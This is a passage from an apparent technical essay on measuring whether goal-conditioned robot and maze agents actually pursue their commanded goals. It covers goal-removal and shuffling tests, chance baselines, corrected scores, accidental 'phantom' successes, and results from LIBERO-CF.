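If removing the goal leaves the score unchanged, the agent wasn't using the goal to earn that score. Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with the moved coin, then made the coin invisible. The agent earned almost the same reward as when it could see the coin, so it must have been hitting coins by accident on its way to the end of the level.

A drop in the score is harder to interpret, because the agent may rely on the goal or the empty input may disrupt it. Without an instruction, π0 succeeded in 28.0% of Spatial episodes and 26.8% of Object episodes. The image-only policy of Lian and colleagues succeeded in 90.2% and 99.6%, so the images contain enough information to do the tasks. π0 may need an instruction to choose a task. But every LIBERO demonstration includes an instruction, so π0 may also behave erratically simply because an empty one is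 unfamiliar.

When the instruction is always empty in the Goal suite, the robot's behaviour cannot depend on the command, so the formula for S above applies exactly. Multiplying S by the number of tasks, k = 10, gives q_1 + … + q_k, the share of episodes in which the robot completed any of the ten tasks, provided that no episode satisfies two. This share is 34% for π0 (10 × 3.4%) and about 100% for OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5.

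Without an instruction, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 complete some task nearly every time, while π0 usually completes none. If π0 had only lacked information about which task to do, it could still have picked one and finished it. Its failures therefore suggest that removing the instruction disrupts it, though it may also have wavered between tasks. There is also some evidence that π0 relies on the instruction more than the other two models do. When Fang and colleagues gave new instructions in Spatial scenes, its gripper touched the named object more often than theirs did. Its low removal score may reflect both disruption and reliance.

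Grant and colleagues found where the loss occurs in π0.5. They recorded the activations, or internal values, of its vision-language part while it worked with the correct instruction, then copied them into the same part during episodes with an empty instruction. Success rose from 6% to 80% on Goal and from 22% to 70% on Object. The part that generates arm movements could evidently still do the tasks but had received poor guidance. This result does not show whether the guidance was poor because the task was unspecified or because the empty input was strange.

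Looking at what a robot does can help show whether it is pursuing a default goal. Fang and colleagues mapped where π0.5 grasped in 50 trials on pick-and-place tasks when it had no instruction. Its grasps still centred mainly on the object it had handled in training, so in those scenes it was largely pursuing its default, even when it did not complete the task.

An evaluator who wants to know whether a benchmark requires goals should therefore train a policy without them, which measures how much a policy can achieve from the scene alone. Removing the goal only at test measures how one policy reacts to an empty input. Fang and colleagues make a similar distinction in their method for improving VLAs, where they compare a robot's actions with and without language. They can get the actions without language by dropping the instruction or by training a separate vision-only model, and they describe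 the separate model as the cleaner estimate.

### Shuffling the goals

An evaluator can avoid the problem of the empty input by shuffling commands, so that the policy receives a command from another episode but is scored on the original goal. Every command is then a familiar sentence, although in the Object and Long suites it may name an object that is not in the scene. Shuffling only among goals that share a scene prevents this.

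A low score is the good outcome in this test. If ten goals share a scene and the evaluator always replaces the command with one of the other nine, a perfectly obedient agent completes the new task and scores 0% on the original. A goal-blind agent that always turns on the stove scores 10%, because that is the original goal in a tenth of the episodes. The gap is much larger under normal commands, where the obedient agent scores 100% and the goal-blind agent scores 10%.

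Evaluators should also score each shuffled episode against the command the agent received. An agent that fails both the original goal and the new one may have had its behavior disrupted by the shuffling, but one that completes the new goal must be using the content of the command. The GR00T models that completed another trained task in over 90% of episodes passed this version of the test.

In a related experiment, Fei and colleagues changed both the object in the instruction and the goal that the test checked. Success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to carry out the original task. These episodes counted as failures, but many would have counted as successes if the test had still checked the original goal.

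### Chance when goals are positions

When goals are positions, an agent that ignores its goal can still reach some goals by being nearby. How often this happens depends on the tolerance radius r (the maximum distance from the goal that counts as success), the size of the space, the time limit, and whether success counts at any step or only at the last.

Suppose that the evaluator draws goals uniformly from a flat area A. If only the last step counts, a goal-blind agent succeeds when the goal lies within r of the place where it stops. A disc of radius r has area πr², so the chance of success b satisfies:

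b ≤ πr² / A.

This holds for every policy that ignores the goal, however skilled, because the agent must stop somewhere and the goal is equally likely to be anywhere in the area. The chance of success is slightly lower if the agent stops near a wall, where part of the disc falls outside the area.

If success counts at any step, the agent succeeds when the goal lies within r of any point on its path. A path of length L covers a strip of width 2r with a half-disc at each end, or a smaller area if the path crosses or doubles back on itself. So:

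b ≤ (2rL + πr²) / A.

The time limit matters because it limits L. An agent that moves a distance d per step for H steps travels at most dH.

As an invented example, suppose an agent moves 0.1 m per step in a 10 m by 10 m room, with a tolerance of 0.5 m. In 200 steps it can travel 20 m. If success is judged only at the last step, an agent that ignores its goal scores at most 0.8%. If reaching the goal at any step counts, it can score up to 20.8%. Doubling the tolerance would raise these limits to 3.1% and 43.1%. With 1,000 steps and the original tolerance, the agent could sweep the room in rows one metre apart and reach nearly every goal without knowing where the goal was.

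Few trained agents would sweep a room like this. An agent that walks 7 m straight to the same spot every time and stops there would score at most 7.8% under the any-step rule. For a tighter baseline, an evaluator can record the paths of a goal-blind policy and count how many test goals those paths reach.

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for goal-conditioned agents, uses the any-step rule and ends an episode as soon as the agent reaches the goal. In the maze tasks, success depends only on the agent's distance from the goal location, not on the positions of its joints. The agent has up to 1,000 steps in the PointMaze tasks. Such long time limits leave room for accidental success, though maze walls restrict which goals an agent can pass.

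Each task in OGBench has five fixed pairs of a starting state and a goal, with small random variations, so the goals do not cover the space uniformly. The reported score is the average over the five pairs. An agent that always went to the location of one test goal would score 20%, or more if it passed another on the way. Park and colleagues designed the benchmark so that each type of task includes at least one on which the best current method scores 20–30%. A baseline that ignores the goal would be useful on tasks that hard, but their main results compare six learning methods and include neither a random agent nor one without a goal.

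In the large PointMaze, for example, the simplest method, which imitates the recorded paths to each goal, scored 29%, and the best scored 86%. An agent that always went to the same place could not plausibly score 86%, but it might get close to 29% if its route passed another goal. The five success rates behind each average would help show whether an agent was ignoring its goal.

#### Goals that already hold

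An agent may also succeed before it does anything. In *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), a simulated robot arm has to move an object to a target. The object's starting position and the target are both random, so the object sometimes starts close enough to the target to count as a success.

Suppose that both positions are uniform within a square of side c. For r no larger than c, the exact probability that they lie within r of each other is:

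πr²/c² − 8r³/(3c³) + r⁴/(2c⁴).

The terms after the first correct for the edges of the square. If the side were 30 cm and the tolerance 5 cm, for example, the probability would be about 7.5%. A robot that never moves would therefore score about 7.5% under both the last-step and any-step rules. If half of the targets were in the air, more than 5 cm from any object on the table, the score would halve.

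The evaluator can leave out such cases or report them separately. They provide no evidence of goal pursuit, and a capable agent can be penalised under the last-step rule for knocking the object away from a target the object already occupied.

### Correcting for the baseline

Once an evaluator has a baseline b, a common way to allow for it is to compute:

corrected score = (S − b) / (1 − b).

The corrected score is 0 if the agent does no better than the baseline and 1 if it always succeeds. In between, it is the agent's gain over the baseline as a share of the largest possible gain. Taking b from the policy that Lian and colleagues trained without instructions gives these values:

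| Suite | Gain, S − b (points) | Largest possible gain, 1 − b (points) | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 7.6 | 9.8 | 78% |
| Object | −0.8 | 0.4 | −200% |
| Long | 6.0 | 14.0 | 43% |
| Goal | 87.6 | 90.2 | 97% |
| All four together | 25.1 | 28.6 | 88% |

The −200% figure is an artefact of dividing by a very small number. The version with instructions scored 0.8 points below the baseline on Object, a difference that could easily be chance. One more success in the suite's 500 episodes would have raised the corrected score by 50 points. When b is close to 1, a test can barely distinguish agents that use their goals from agents that ignore them, so the evaluator should say this and give no corrected score.

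The combined figure of 88% mostly reflects the result for Goal. It is the average of the four corrected scores weighted by their largest possible gains, and Goal accounts for 79% of the total weight. A plain average would be 4%, because Object's corrected score is so low. It is better to report the suites separately.

The corrected score also depends on the choice of baseline, b. With an instruction, π0 succeeded in 96.8% of Spatial episodes. Its corrected score is 96% if b is its own success rate with an empty instruction (28.0%), but 67% if b is the success rate of the policy trained without instructions (90.2%). The second figure is rough because the two baselines come from different models. Still, the comparison shows that when an empty input disrupts an agent, the agent can seem to depend on its goals more than the test can establish.

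The formula also assumes that a perfect score is possible. On RoboCasa, the corrected score is only 6%, but the version with instructions failed more than half of its episodes, and many of those failures may have been clumsiness. A skilled robot that used its instructions might have gained much more. Shah and colleagues avoided this problem when they measured how strongly an agent in another grid world went after trees. They divided its gain over a random agent by the gain of an agent that always headed for trees:

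affinity = (agent − random) / (tree-seeking agent − random).

An evaluator of goal-conditioned agents could do the same and replace the 1 in the denominator with the success rate of a person operating the robot or of another agent known to follow its commands.

### Agents that follow only familiar commands

All these baselines compare an agent's score with what an agent could score without a goal. An agent that follows every familiar command but falls back on a default for unfamiliar ones easily beats them. Its score drops sharply when the evaluator removes or shuffles the familiar goals, because it does use them. π0.5 scores 98% on Goal with instructions and about 10% without them, yet it often returns to its training task when Fang and colleagues give it a new instruction in a familiar scene.

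Adding a few unfamiliar goals to the test does not solve the problem if the evaluator still reports one number. In a scene with ten familiar goals and two unfamiliar ones, all equally common in the test, one agent might obey the ten familiar commands perfectly but respond to both unfamiliar ones by turning on the stove, a familiar task. A second agent might pursue all twelve goals but fail one episode in six because it drops something. Both score 83.3%. The goal-blind ceiling is 1/12, or 8.3%, so both have a corrected score of 82%.

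## Accidental success when a new goal lies near a frequent one

An agent that pursues its default goal when given an unfamiliar one may still pass the success test if the two goals are close enough. In the invented example of the collapsed agent, this happened in 60% of episodes with nearby held-out goals. To interpret such a score, an evaluator needs to know how accidental successes arise and how many to expect.

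### Three routes

The commanded goal may lie on the path to the default goal. Suppose a delivery robot always drives to the far end of a corridor, and a user sends it to a door halfway along. If reaching the goal at any step counts as success, the robot succeeds by driving past the door. The recording may not show that it would have kept going, because some benchmarks end an episode at the first state that the success test accepts. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited the success tests of three such benchmarks, all in simulated robot manipulation.

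An evaluator can require the goal to hold for some time, and Song and colleagues chose one second for their repaired tests. With that requirement, a robot that is only passing through fails if it leaves the goal region in less than a second. A robot moving at speed v through the center of a circular goal region of radius r stays inside for 2r/v seconds. With a tolerance of 0.5 m and a speed of 0.5 m/s, that is two seconds, so the delivery robot would still be counted as successful. It would fail if the evaluator checked only the last step.

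The evaluator can also leave out cases where one goal lies on the way to the other. Langosco and colleagues did this with an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time over 102 runs, not counting runs where it had to pass through the red line to get there.

A new goal can also fall within the success tolerance around the default. Suppose a robot always sets a mug down on the same spot, and a user asks for a spot 2 cm to the left. With a tolerance of 3 cm, the robot passes without changing its aim. Requiring a hold time or scoring only the last step makes no difference, because the mug stays where it is. If the requested spot is 4 cm away, an exact placement on the default spot fails, but one that misses by a centimetre in the right direction passes, so placement error can raise the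 rate of accidental success. To rule out such accidents, the evaluator must place test goals further from the default than the tolerance plus the robot's largest likely placement error.

A success test may accept a larger region than its tolerance suggests. Song and colleagues examined a test meant to check that an object is on a stand. It requires the object to be within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and both grippers to have received the command to open, but it does not check height. The test passed an object that a gripper was still holding 21 cm above the stand.

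Finally, an agent doing its default task may pass the commanded task's test because the two tasks share enough steps. One benchmark instructs the robot to shake a bottle but counts the attempt as a success once the bottle is 3 cm off the table, so a robot that only ever lifts bottles would pass.

Song and colleagues define a phantom success as a test passing an execution that does not fulfil the instruction. Across 142 tasks, they found 40 distinct defects that cause phantom successes and 21 that make a test reject valid executions. A phantom success need not involve the wrong goal, since a robot that tries to shake the bottle but stalls after lifting it also gets one. The researchers staged the states that expose each defect, so the audit shows which tests a collapsed robot could pass by accident, but not how often this happens. Rescoring episodes from released policies with repaired tests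 changed the verdict, in either direction, for up to 9.1% of a policy's episodes.

### Cheese near the corner

The most detailed data on nearness come from one of 15 versions of a maze agent that Langosco and colleagues trained. To train version n, they placed the cheese at random in the top right n × n squares of the maze. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied version 5 in mazes where the cheese could lie anywhere. The agent, a simulated mouse, sees the cheese but receives no command, so a commanded agent might behave differently.

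The mazes have no loops, so there is only one shortest route from the start to any square. The decision square is where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the corner. Some mazes have no decision square because the cheese lies on the way to the corner. In those mazes, a mouse heading for the corner runs into the cheese, which ends the episode.

Mini and colleagues ran the agent once in each of 10,000 random mazes and kept 5,239 of the runs. They discarded mazes that had no decision square or had the cheese in the top right 5 × 5 squares, where it had been in training and was probably only a few steps from the decision square. In the 4,761 discarded mazes, reaching the cheese is weak evidence of which goal the agent was pursuing.

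The mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time in the retained mazes, so version 5 had not simply collapsed to going to the corner. Versions 1 and 2, which trained with the cheese in a smaller area, did not pursue cheese outside the top right 5 × 5 squares.

The researchers then tried to predict from distances in the maze whether the mouse would reach the cheese. They used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, and tested it on mazes that were not used to fit it. Always guessing that the mouse reaches the cheese is right 71.4% of the time, so a distance is useful only if predictions based on it are right more often than that.

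| Distances used for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always guess that the mouse reaches the cheese) | 71.4% |
| Cheese to corner square, along the route | 73.2% |
| Decision square to cheese, along the route | 75.4% |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | 76.1% |
| Cheese to corner square, straight line | 77.3% |
| Cheese to top right 5 × 5 region, straight line | 77.5% |
| Three together: cheese to corner square (straight line), decision square to cheese (both ways) | 82.4% |

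For each of these distances taken alone, a greater distance made the mouse less likely to reach the cheese. The best single predictor is the cheese's distance from the region where it always lay in training. Predictions based on the distance from the decision square to the corner were slightly less accurate than the baseline. The three-distance model is wrong in 17.6% of mazes, compared with 28.6% for the constant guess. Without the cheese's distance from the corner, the model's accuracy falls from 82.4% to 75.9%. Removing either of the other two distances lowers accuracy by less than one point.

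These distances are strongly correlated, so their effects are hard to separate and even the sign of a regression coefficient can mislead. The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese has a correlation of 0.886 with the length of the route between them. When the researchers used six distances at once, accuracy rose to 84.1%, but a longer route from the cheese to the corner appeared to make success more likely, the opposite of its effect when used alone. They kept the three distances whose coefficients each kept the same sign across 2,000 random splits of the data, and they warn against relying on the sizes of the coefficients.

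In a companion blog post, Peli and Alex, two of the paper's authors, call the procedure non-rigorous. They are confident that the cheese's distance from the corner and the length of the route to the cheese matter. They are less sure about the straight-line distance from the decision square, because dropping it did not reduce accuracy in a second batch of 10,000 runs. In regressions on 13 versions of the agent, with training regions from 3 × 3 to 15 × 15 squares, the first two measures had a negative effect every time.

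### Accident or stronger pursuit?

The mouse finds cheese near the corner more often, possibly by accident. The policy chooses its moves partly at random, so a mouse heading for the corner may stray onto cheese a step or two off its route. Or the mouse may pursue cheese more strongly when the maze looks like those it trained in. Both explanations predict the accuracies in the table. A map of success by cheese position, like those of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, wouldn't distinguish between them either.

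Differences in maze difficulty also make success rates harder to interpret. Only a large maze can have cheese far from the corner, and a longer route gives even a mouse pursuing the cheese more chances to take a wrong turn. Peli and Alex therefore looked at how likely the mouse was to take the first step towards the cheese at the decision square, which does not depend on how many correct moves must follow. When they edited mazes by hand to lengthen the route to the cheese without changing the straight-line distances, this probability reliably fell. Route length therefore affects success at least partly through the mouse's choice of direction.

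There is also some evidence that nearness to the corner affects that choice. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini and colleagues, 2023), an earlier blog post from the same project, compares two mazes. The mouse makes a four-square detour to fetch cheese close to the corner in one maze, but does not make a two-square detour for cheese further from the corner in the other. A four-square detour is hard to explain as accidental wandering, though the researchers chose these mazes to illustrate the effect.

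Mini and colleagues also found 11 channels, or groups of internal values, that track the position of the cheese in the network, and replaced their values with values from other mazes. The most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was elsewhere in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. So the mouse's choice depends on where the network represents the cheese. In one illustrated maze, the mouse went to the substituted position when that position was close to the corner and ignored it when it was far from the corner. The walls were the same in both cases, so this result supports the explanation that the mouse pursues the cheese more strongly when the situation looks familiar.

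But accident also plays a part. In another experiment, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese from 100 mazes and scored each square by how readily the policy would walk directly to it. Squares near the route to the corner tended to score higher. Putting cheese on a square raised its score further, on average.

Each of these scores is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves, not a success rate. The mean removes the effect of route length. A mouse with a score of 0.9 has only a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of walking a 20-step route without a wrong move. The score also doesn't account for a mouse that takes a wrong turn and comes back. We therefore cannot tell from the experiment how many of the mouse's successes were accidents.

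### Measuring accidental success

An evaluator can measure accidental success directly by having the agent pursue its default goal and checking which other goals it satisfies. The procedure below is a proposal, not a published protocol. Let d be the default goal, g a test goal, and a(g) the probability that an agent pursuing d passes the test for g.

1. Start the agent from the same states as in the real test, and command d.
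2. Let each episode run to the real time limit, even after the agent has reached d, and record every state.
3. Apply the success test for g to each recorded trajectory. The share that pass is the estimate of a(g).
4. Repeat step 3 for every test goal, and average the results with the same weights as the success rate S.

In symbols, with n recorded trajectories, Y_i(g) = 1 if trajectory i passes the test for g and 0 otherwise, and w_g for the weight of goal g:

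a(g) = (Y_1(g) + … + Y_n(g)) / n, and a = Σ w_g a(g).

One batch of recordings can be reused for every goal with the same starting states. The tolerance and time limit must match the real test, because they affect a(g) just as they affect a goal-blind agent's score. The procedure works for instructions as well as positions, because it needs only the success tests, not a measure of how similar two instructions are.

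In this invented example, the delivery robot makes 50 runs to its default goal, the end of the corridor, with a tolerance of 0.5 m. The three test goals have equal weight.

| Test goal | How the default run can satisfy it | Runs that pass | a(g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door halfway along the corridor | It lies on the path | 48 of 50 | 0.96 |
| Chair 0.4 m beyond the usual stopping place | It lies within the tolerance | 42 of 50 | 0.84 |
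| Desk in a side room | It cannot | 0 of 50 | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.60 |

Parts of the procedure have precedents. Langosco and colleagues counted how often their CoinRun agent hit a coin it could not see. Jang and colleagues checked every task's predicate while VLAs ran with an empty instruction, but credited each episode to the first task the robot completed. For a(g), the evaluator has to count every goal satisfied before time runs out, because a real test of g would continue until then.

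Commanding the default also has an advantage over giving an empty instruction, because a familiar command should not disrupt the robot. But the evaluator must first know the default, and training frequency alone may not reveal it.

### From success to pursuit

With a measured, an evaluator can estimate how often the agent pursued the goal it received. Let f be the share of episodes in which it did so, and suppose that it pursued the default in all the others. Let c be its success rate when it pursues the commanded goal. The overall success rate is then:

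S = f c + (1 − f) a.

Subtracting a from both sides gives S − a = f (c − a), and so:

f = (S − a) / (c − a).

Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of the commands it pursues (c = 0.9) and on 75% of all commands (S = 0.75). If it never succeeds by accident (a = 0), the fraction of commands it pursues is f = 0.75/0.9, or about 83%. If it succeeds by accident on 60% of the commands it doesn't pursue (a = 0.6), as in the corridor, then f = 0.15/0.3, or 50%. The same success rate could therefore come from an agent that pursues 83% of its commands or one that pursues only half. In the second case, accidents supply 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 of the 0.75, or 40% of the successes. If a were 0.75, f would be zero, and all the successes would be accidental.

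When c is unknown, the evaluator can set it to 1. A higher c gives a lower f as long as S is above a, so this gives the lowest f consistent with the model:

f ≥ (S − a) / (1 − a).

This is the corrected score with a as the baseline, and it is 0.375 in the corridor. The maze agent's S is 0.714 in the mazes with a real choice. If the mouse never reached the cheese by accident, f would be at least 0.71. If 30% of its corner-bound runs reached the cheese anyway, f would be at least 0.59.

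The estimate of f becomes more sensitive to errors in S as a approaches c. With c = 0.9, an error of one percentage point in S changes f by 1.1 points if a = 0, but by 3.3 points if a = 0.6. If a equals c, the test cases can't be used to tell the two goals apart, because every value of f gives the same S.

The equation still holds when the success test is faulty, provided that the evaluator uses the same test to measure S, a and c. A test that passes incomplete executions tends to raise a, and one that rejects valid executions tends to lower c. Either error narrows the gap between a and c, which makes f less precise.

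### When the estimate fails

The formula assumes that the agent always pursues either the command or the default, but real agents may do neither. When Jang and colleagues gave six VLAs an empty instruction, all six moved in every episode, but the five that often completed a task did so in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes and finished nothing in the rest. The maze agent also sometimes goes to neither the cheese nor the corner.

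If a share u of the episodes goes to behaviour that never succeeds, the equation becomes S = f c + (1 − f − u) a, and so:

f = (S − a + u a) / (c − a).

In the corridor example, u = 0.1 raises f from 0.5 to 0.7, so the simple formula underestimates pursuit when the agent pursues neither the commanded goal nor the default in some failures. If S is below a, f is negative, which is a sign of this problem or of chance variation in a small sample.

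The procedure for a(g) also assumes that an agent moves in the same way whether a user commands the default or the agent falls back on it. An unfamiliar command might make the arm hesitate or send it to a point between the two goals. The evaluator can check this assumption by taking episodes in which other unfamiliar commands led to the default and scoring them against g. If their pass rate differs from that of the commanded runs, they give a better estimate of a(g). An agent with several defaults needs a separate set of runs for each, weighted by how often the agent falls back on it.

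The agent may be less skilled at reaching new goals than familiar ones, even when it pursues them, so a c estimated from the plentiful episodes on familiar goals may be too high. Fang and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests on a real robot by counting attempts as well as successes. Told to pick up a can of Fanta in a scene with Coke and Sprite, π0.5 went for the right can in nine of ten trials and picked it up in six. So f was 0.9 and c was 6/9, or 0.67. If an evaluator had assumed a c of 0.95 from familiar tasks, the formula would have given an f of 0.63, and some failures to grasp the right can would have been counted as pursuit of the wrong goal.

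Counting attempts works well when the objects are far apart. Attempts are much harder to count when the commanded goal lies on the way to the default, because the agent moves the same way toward either goal until it reaches the commanded one. These cases also have the highest a.

Averaging over goals can also bias f. Suppose c is 0.9 for two equally common goals. The first lies near the default, with a = 0.8, and the agent always pursues it. The second lies far away, with a = 0, and the agent pursues it a fifth of the time. The success rates are 0.9 and 0.18, which average 0.54, and the average a is 0.4. Applying the formula to these averages gives f = 0.28, although the agent pursued the commanded goal in 60% of episodes. This error arises when an agent pursues goals near its default more often than distant ones, as the maze agent seems to. If the agent instead ignored the near goal and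 always pursued the far one, the formula would give 0.9, although the true share would be 0.5. Calculating f for each goal and then averaging avoids both errors, but it requires enough episodes for every goal.

An agent may also change course within an episode. In one maze that Turner and colleagues show, the mouse comes within three squares of the cheese and then heads for the corner. Peli and Alex suspect that the agent's priorities shift with its position in the maze. If so, the agent may pursue each goal for part of an episode, and the evaluator has to choose a point at which to classify the episode. The decision square is a natural choice in a maze without loops, but a robot arm moving over a table may have no single point where the paths to two goals separate.

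## Grouping test goals by how often they were trained

An evaluator who knows what an agent practised can group the test goals by training exposure and report a success rate for each group. If the agent has collapsed to its frequent goals, its success rate should fall sharply as exposure falls, even when the pooled rate is high. The evaluator has to decide what counts as exposure, and then check whether the agent fails at rare goals because it pursues frequent ones instead or for some other reason.

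### Three measures of exposure

Let n(g, s) be the number of training episodes with goal g in scene s. These counts give three measures of exposure:

- episodes per goal, N(g) = Σ_s n(g, s);
- share of all training, p(g) = N(g) / Σ_h N(h), where h runs over all the goals;
- share within the scene, p(g | s) = n(g, s) / Σ_h n(h, s).

The number of training episodes for a goal mostly affects whether the agent has the skill to reach it. A robot that has seen five demonstrations of a task may not be able to do it, whatever else it practised. The two shares describe how strongly other goals compete with that goal.

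All three measures depend on what the evaluator treats as one goal. In *JEPA-WAM* (2026), robot policies learned from 1,370 demonstrations, including 150 for each of five pick-and-place tasks and 80 for each of four handover tasks. The researchers chose these numbers to test whether a policy would still hand objects over when told to. If each task counts as one goal, a pick-and-place task makes up 10.9% of the training data and a handover task 5.8%, a ratio of about 1.9. Grouping the tasks by behaviour gives shares of 55% and 23%, a ratio of about 2.3.

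The gap between levels can be much larger. *Lost in Reconstruction* (2026) reports that the verbs "move" and "put" account for 65% of the episodes in BridgeV2, a large collection of robot demonstrations, while 15 other verbs make up the rest. An instruction such as "put the corn into the pot" may be rare even though its verb is very common. Defaults can also form at the level of a behaviour. In an example from *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (2025), a robot trained on far more demonstrations of opening a drawer than of moving a slider learns to open the drawer but can struggle with the slider.

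### Why the share within the scene can matter most

Suppose a robot has learned from 1,000 demonstrations, 50 of them in the kitchen where the evaluator will test it. The numbers are invented.

| Command | Other kitchens | Test kitchen | Share of all training | Share in the test kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the bowl on the plate | 600 | 0 | 60% | 0% |
| Turn on the stove | 300 | 0 | 30% | 0% |
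| Open the drawer | 50 | 50 | 10% | 100% |

If the robot has collapsed to the local default, it will open the drawer whatever the command. An evaluator who groups commands by their share of all training will see the rarest command succeed and the most common one fail, and may conclude that frequency does not matter. Grouping by p(g | s) instead shows that the command that succeeds is the one trained most often in that state.

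The share within the scene matters because the policy observes which scene it is in. A policy that ignored its command would fit the demonstrations best by doing each task with probability p(g | s), so in the test kitchen it would always open the drawer. In the bound that Lian and colleagues use, H(ℓ | v) is the entropy of this distribution, with the instruction ℓ as the goal and the image v as the scene.

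Every task in the standard LIBERO suites makes up 2.5% of the training data, so an evaluator can't use that share to group the tasks. But a task makes up 10% of the data for its scene in the Goal suite and 100% in the other suites.

A count of zero for a goal in a scene can also mean that the scene is new. Chen and colleagues kept the instruction, target object and goal fixed, and varied only the other objects on the table. They gave some arrangements many demonstrations and others few or none. Success was generally lower on arrangements with fewer demonstrations, even though the robot had no other goal to fall back on. The evaluator should therefore also report the total number of episodes in each scene. Default-goal collapse is a plausible reason for failure if a goal has no episodes in a scene that has hundreds, but if the scene has none, the robot may fail because the scene is unfamiliar.

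### Goals that are hard to count

Some learning methods relabel episodes with different goals after collecting them. Hindsight Experience Replay, for example, stores an episode again as if its goal had been one that the agent actually reached. Suppose that 1,000 training episodes command A and B equally often, but the agent ends up at A in 900 of them and at B in the other 100. If the method stores each episode once with the commanded goal and once with the final one, A labels 1,400 of the 2,000 stored episodes, or 70%, although it was commanded in only half of the training episodes. The evaluator should therefore count goals after relabelling. When goals are positions, hardly any will repeat exactly, so the evaluator can count the training goals within the success tolerance of the test goal.

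Paraphrases raise the opposite problem, because one goal can have many wordings. In *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*, Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026) reworded the instructions of LIBERO-Goal without changing the tasks. π0.5 succeeded 95.0% of the time when they substituted synonyms, but 30.4% of the time when they replaced object names with descriptions, such as a sealed container for "grape-based drinks" for a wine bottle. Counting by goal makes both versions look equally familiar, and counting by exact sentence makes both look new, so neither count predicts the difference. It helps to record separately how often the goal and the wording appeared in training.

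Repeating data raises a goal's share without adding new examples. Zhu and colleagues tried this with their ten LIBERO tasks. They drew task j with probability

p_j = n_j^q / Σ_i n_i^q,

where n_j is its number of demonstrations. With q = 1 the tasks keep their original shares, and with q = 0 they would all be equal. At q = 0.25, the share of the rarest task rises from 3.2% to 7.9%, but the robot still sees the same five demonstrations. The average success rate rose by only 0.6 points. An evaluator who reports only the sampling share would make the rare tasks look better covered than they are.

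Exposure to a goal is hardest to count in pretraining. Developers usually start with a model already trained on large and varied datasets, then fine-tune it on the tasks of interest. Outsiders can rarely count the goals in the earlier data, so "zero exposure" usually means no examples in fine-tuning. Pretraining can still make a substantial difference. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 without any demonstrations of picking up a Rubik's cube or a basketball, then tested it on a real robot. It picked up the cube in 50% of trials and the ball in 60%, and they attribute this success to pretraining. Four of the five failures with the cube were counterfactual failures.

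### Bins or a curve

Once the counts are ready, the evaluator can sort goals into bins or plot success against frequency. Bins are easy to read, but they can hide large differences between goals in the same bin. Zhu and colleagues put the three tasks with the most demonstrations in one group and the other seven in another. This puts a task with 19 demonstrations in the same group as one with 46, but in a different group from one with 15. The seven rarer tasks average 14.8% success, but one of them, moving the ketchup to a basket, succeeded 56.7% of the time, the same rate as the task with 46 demonstrations, and two others never succeeded.

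A curve keeps the counts, but its shape depends on the scale. Chen and colleagues define the rarity of a task, which they use to weight part of their training objective, as

r = (N_max − N) / (N_max − N_min),

where N is the task's number of demonstrations and N_max and N_min are the largest and smallest numbers for any task. With the same ten tasks, this puts the seven rarer ones between 0.76 and 1, crowded at one end. On a logarithmic scale with the same endpoints, they would lie between 0.50 and 1. A logarithmic scale treats going from five demonstrations to ten as the same step as going from 23 to 46, which is more plausible if each extra demonstration teaches less than the one before.

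Goals that the agent never practised need their own group, because a log scale cannot show zero and a smooth curve could hide a jump between no demonstrations and one. The evaluator can plot ten or so goals as individual points, but hundreds need to be binned. Choosing the bin edges before seeing the results prevents the evaluator from picking edges that exaggerate or hide a gap.

### New commands in familiar scenes

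Fang and colleagues built a benchmark, LIBERO-CF, to test robots on goals they rarely or never encountered in training, set in familiar scenes. They kept LIBERO's scene layouts and wrote new instructions that a robot could carry out there. The 50 tasks form four suites. CF-Spatial turns former background objects into targets, CF-Object targets different objects, CF-Long has new chores with several steps, and CF-OOD uses objects that did not appear in fine-tuning.

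The researchers ran each task 50 times. The "Faithful" score is the share of episodes in which the robot followed the instruction, and the "Biased" score is the share in which it did the scene's original training task instead. The table gives both scores as percentages, with Faithful first.

| Suite | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0.5 | X-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF-Spatial | 1.1 / 80.7 | 34.4 / 19.1 | 24.4 / 56.9 | 3.2 / 58.9 |
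| CF-Object | 0.0 / 97.6 | 0.0 / 45.0 | 5.8 / 66.8 | 0.0 / 50.2 |
| CF-Long | 0.2 / 54.4 | 1.1 / 63.1 | 15.8 / 50.4 | 47.6 / 9.1 |
| CF-OOD | 0.1 / 81.7 | 2.7 / 52.9 | 6.9 / 69.6 | 4.4 / 38.8 |
| Average | 0.4 / 78.6 | 9.6 / 45.0 | 13.2 / 60.9 | 13.8 / 39.3 |

π0.5, which averages 96.9% on the standard suites, does what it is told in only 13.2% of episodes here and performs the original task in 60.9%. OpenVLA-OFT and π0 also exceed 94% on the standard suites, but they complete fewer than 10% of the new commands. If the new commands made up 5% of a test and the standard ones 95%, π0.5 would still score 92.7%.

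The averages also hide differences between suites. X-VLA and π0.5 have almost the same average Faithful score, but 86% of X-VLA's total comes from CF-Long, where it followed the instruction far more often than any other model. π0 did best on CF-Spatial and almost never succeeded elsewhere. All the commands are new or nearly new in their scenes, so how often a command was trained in its scene cannot explain these differences.

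#### What the Biased score adds

On CF-Object, OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and X-VLA all had a Faithful score of 0.0%, so that score alone doesn't distinguish them. Their Biased scores were 97.6%, 45.0% and 50.2%, respectively. OpenVLA-OFT completed the old task in nearly every episode, which is almost pure default-goal collapse. The other two completed it in about half of their episodes and finished neither task in the rest.

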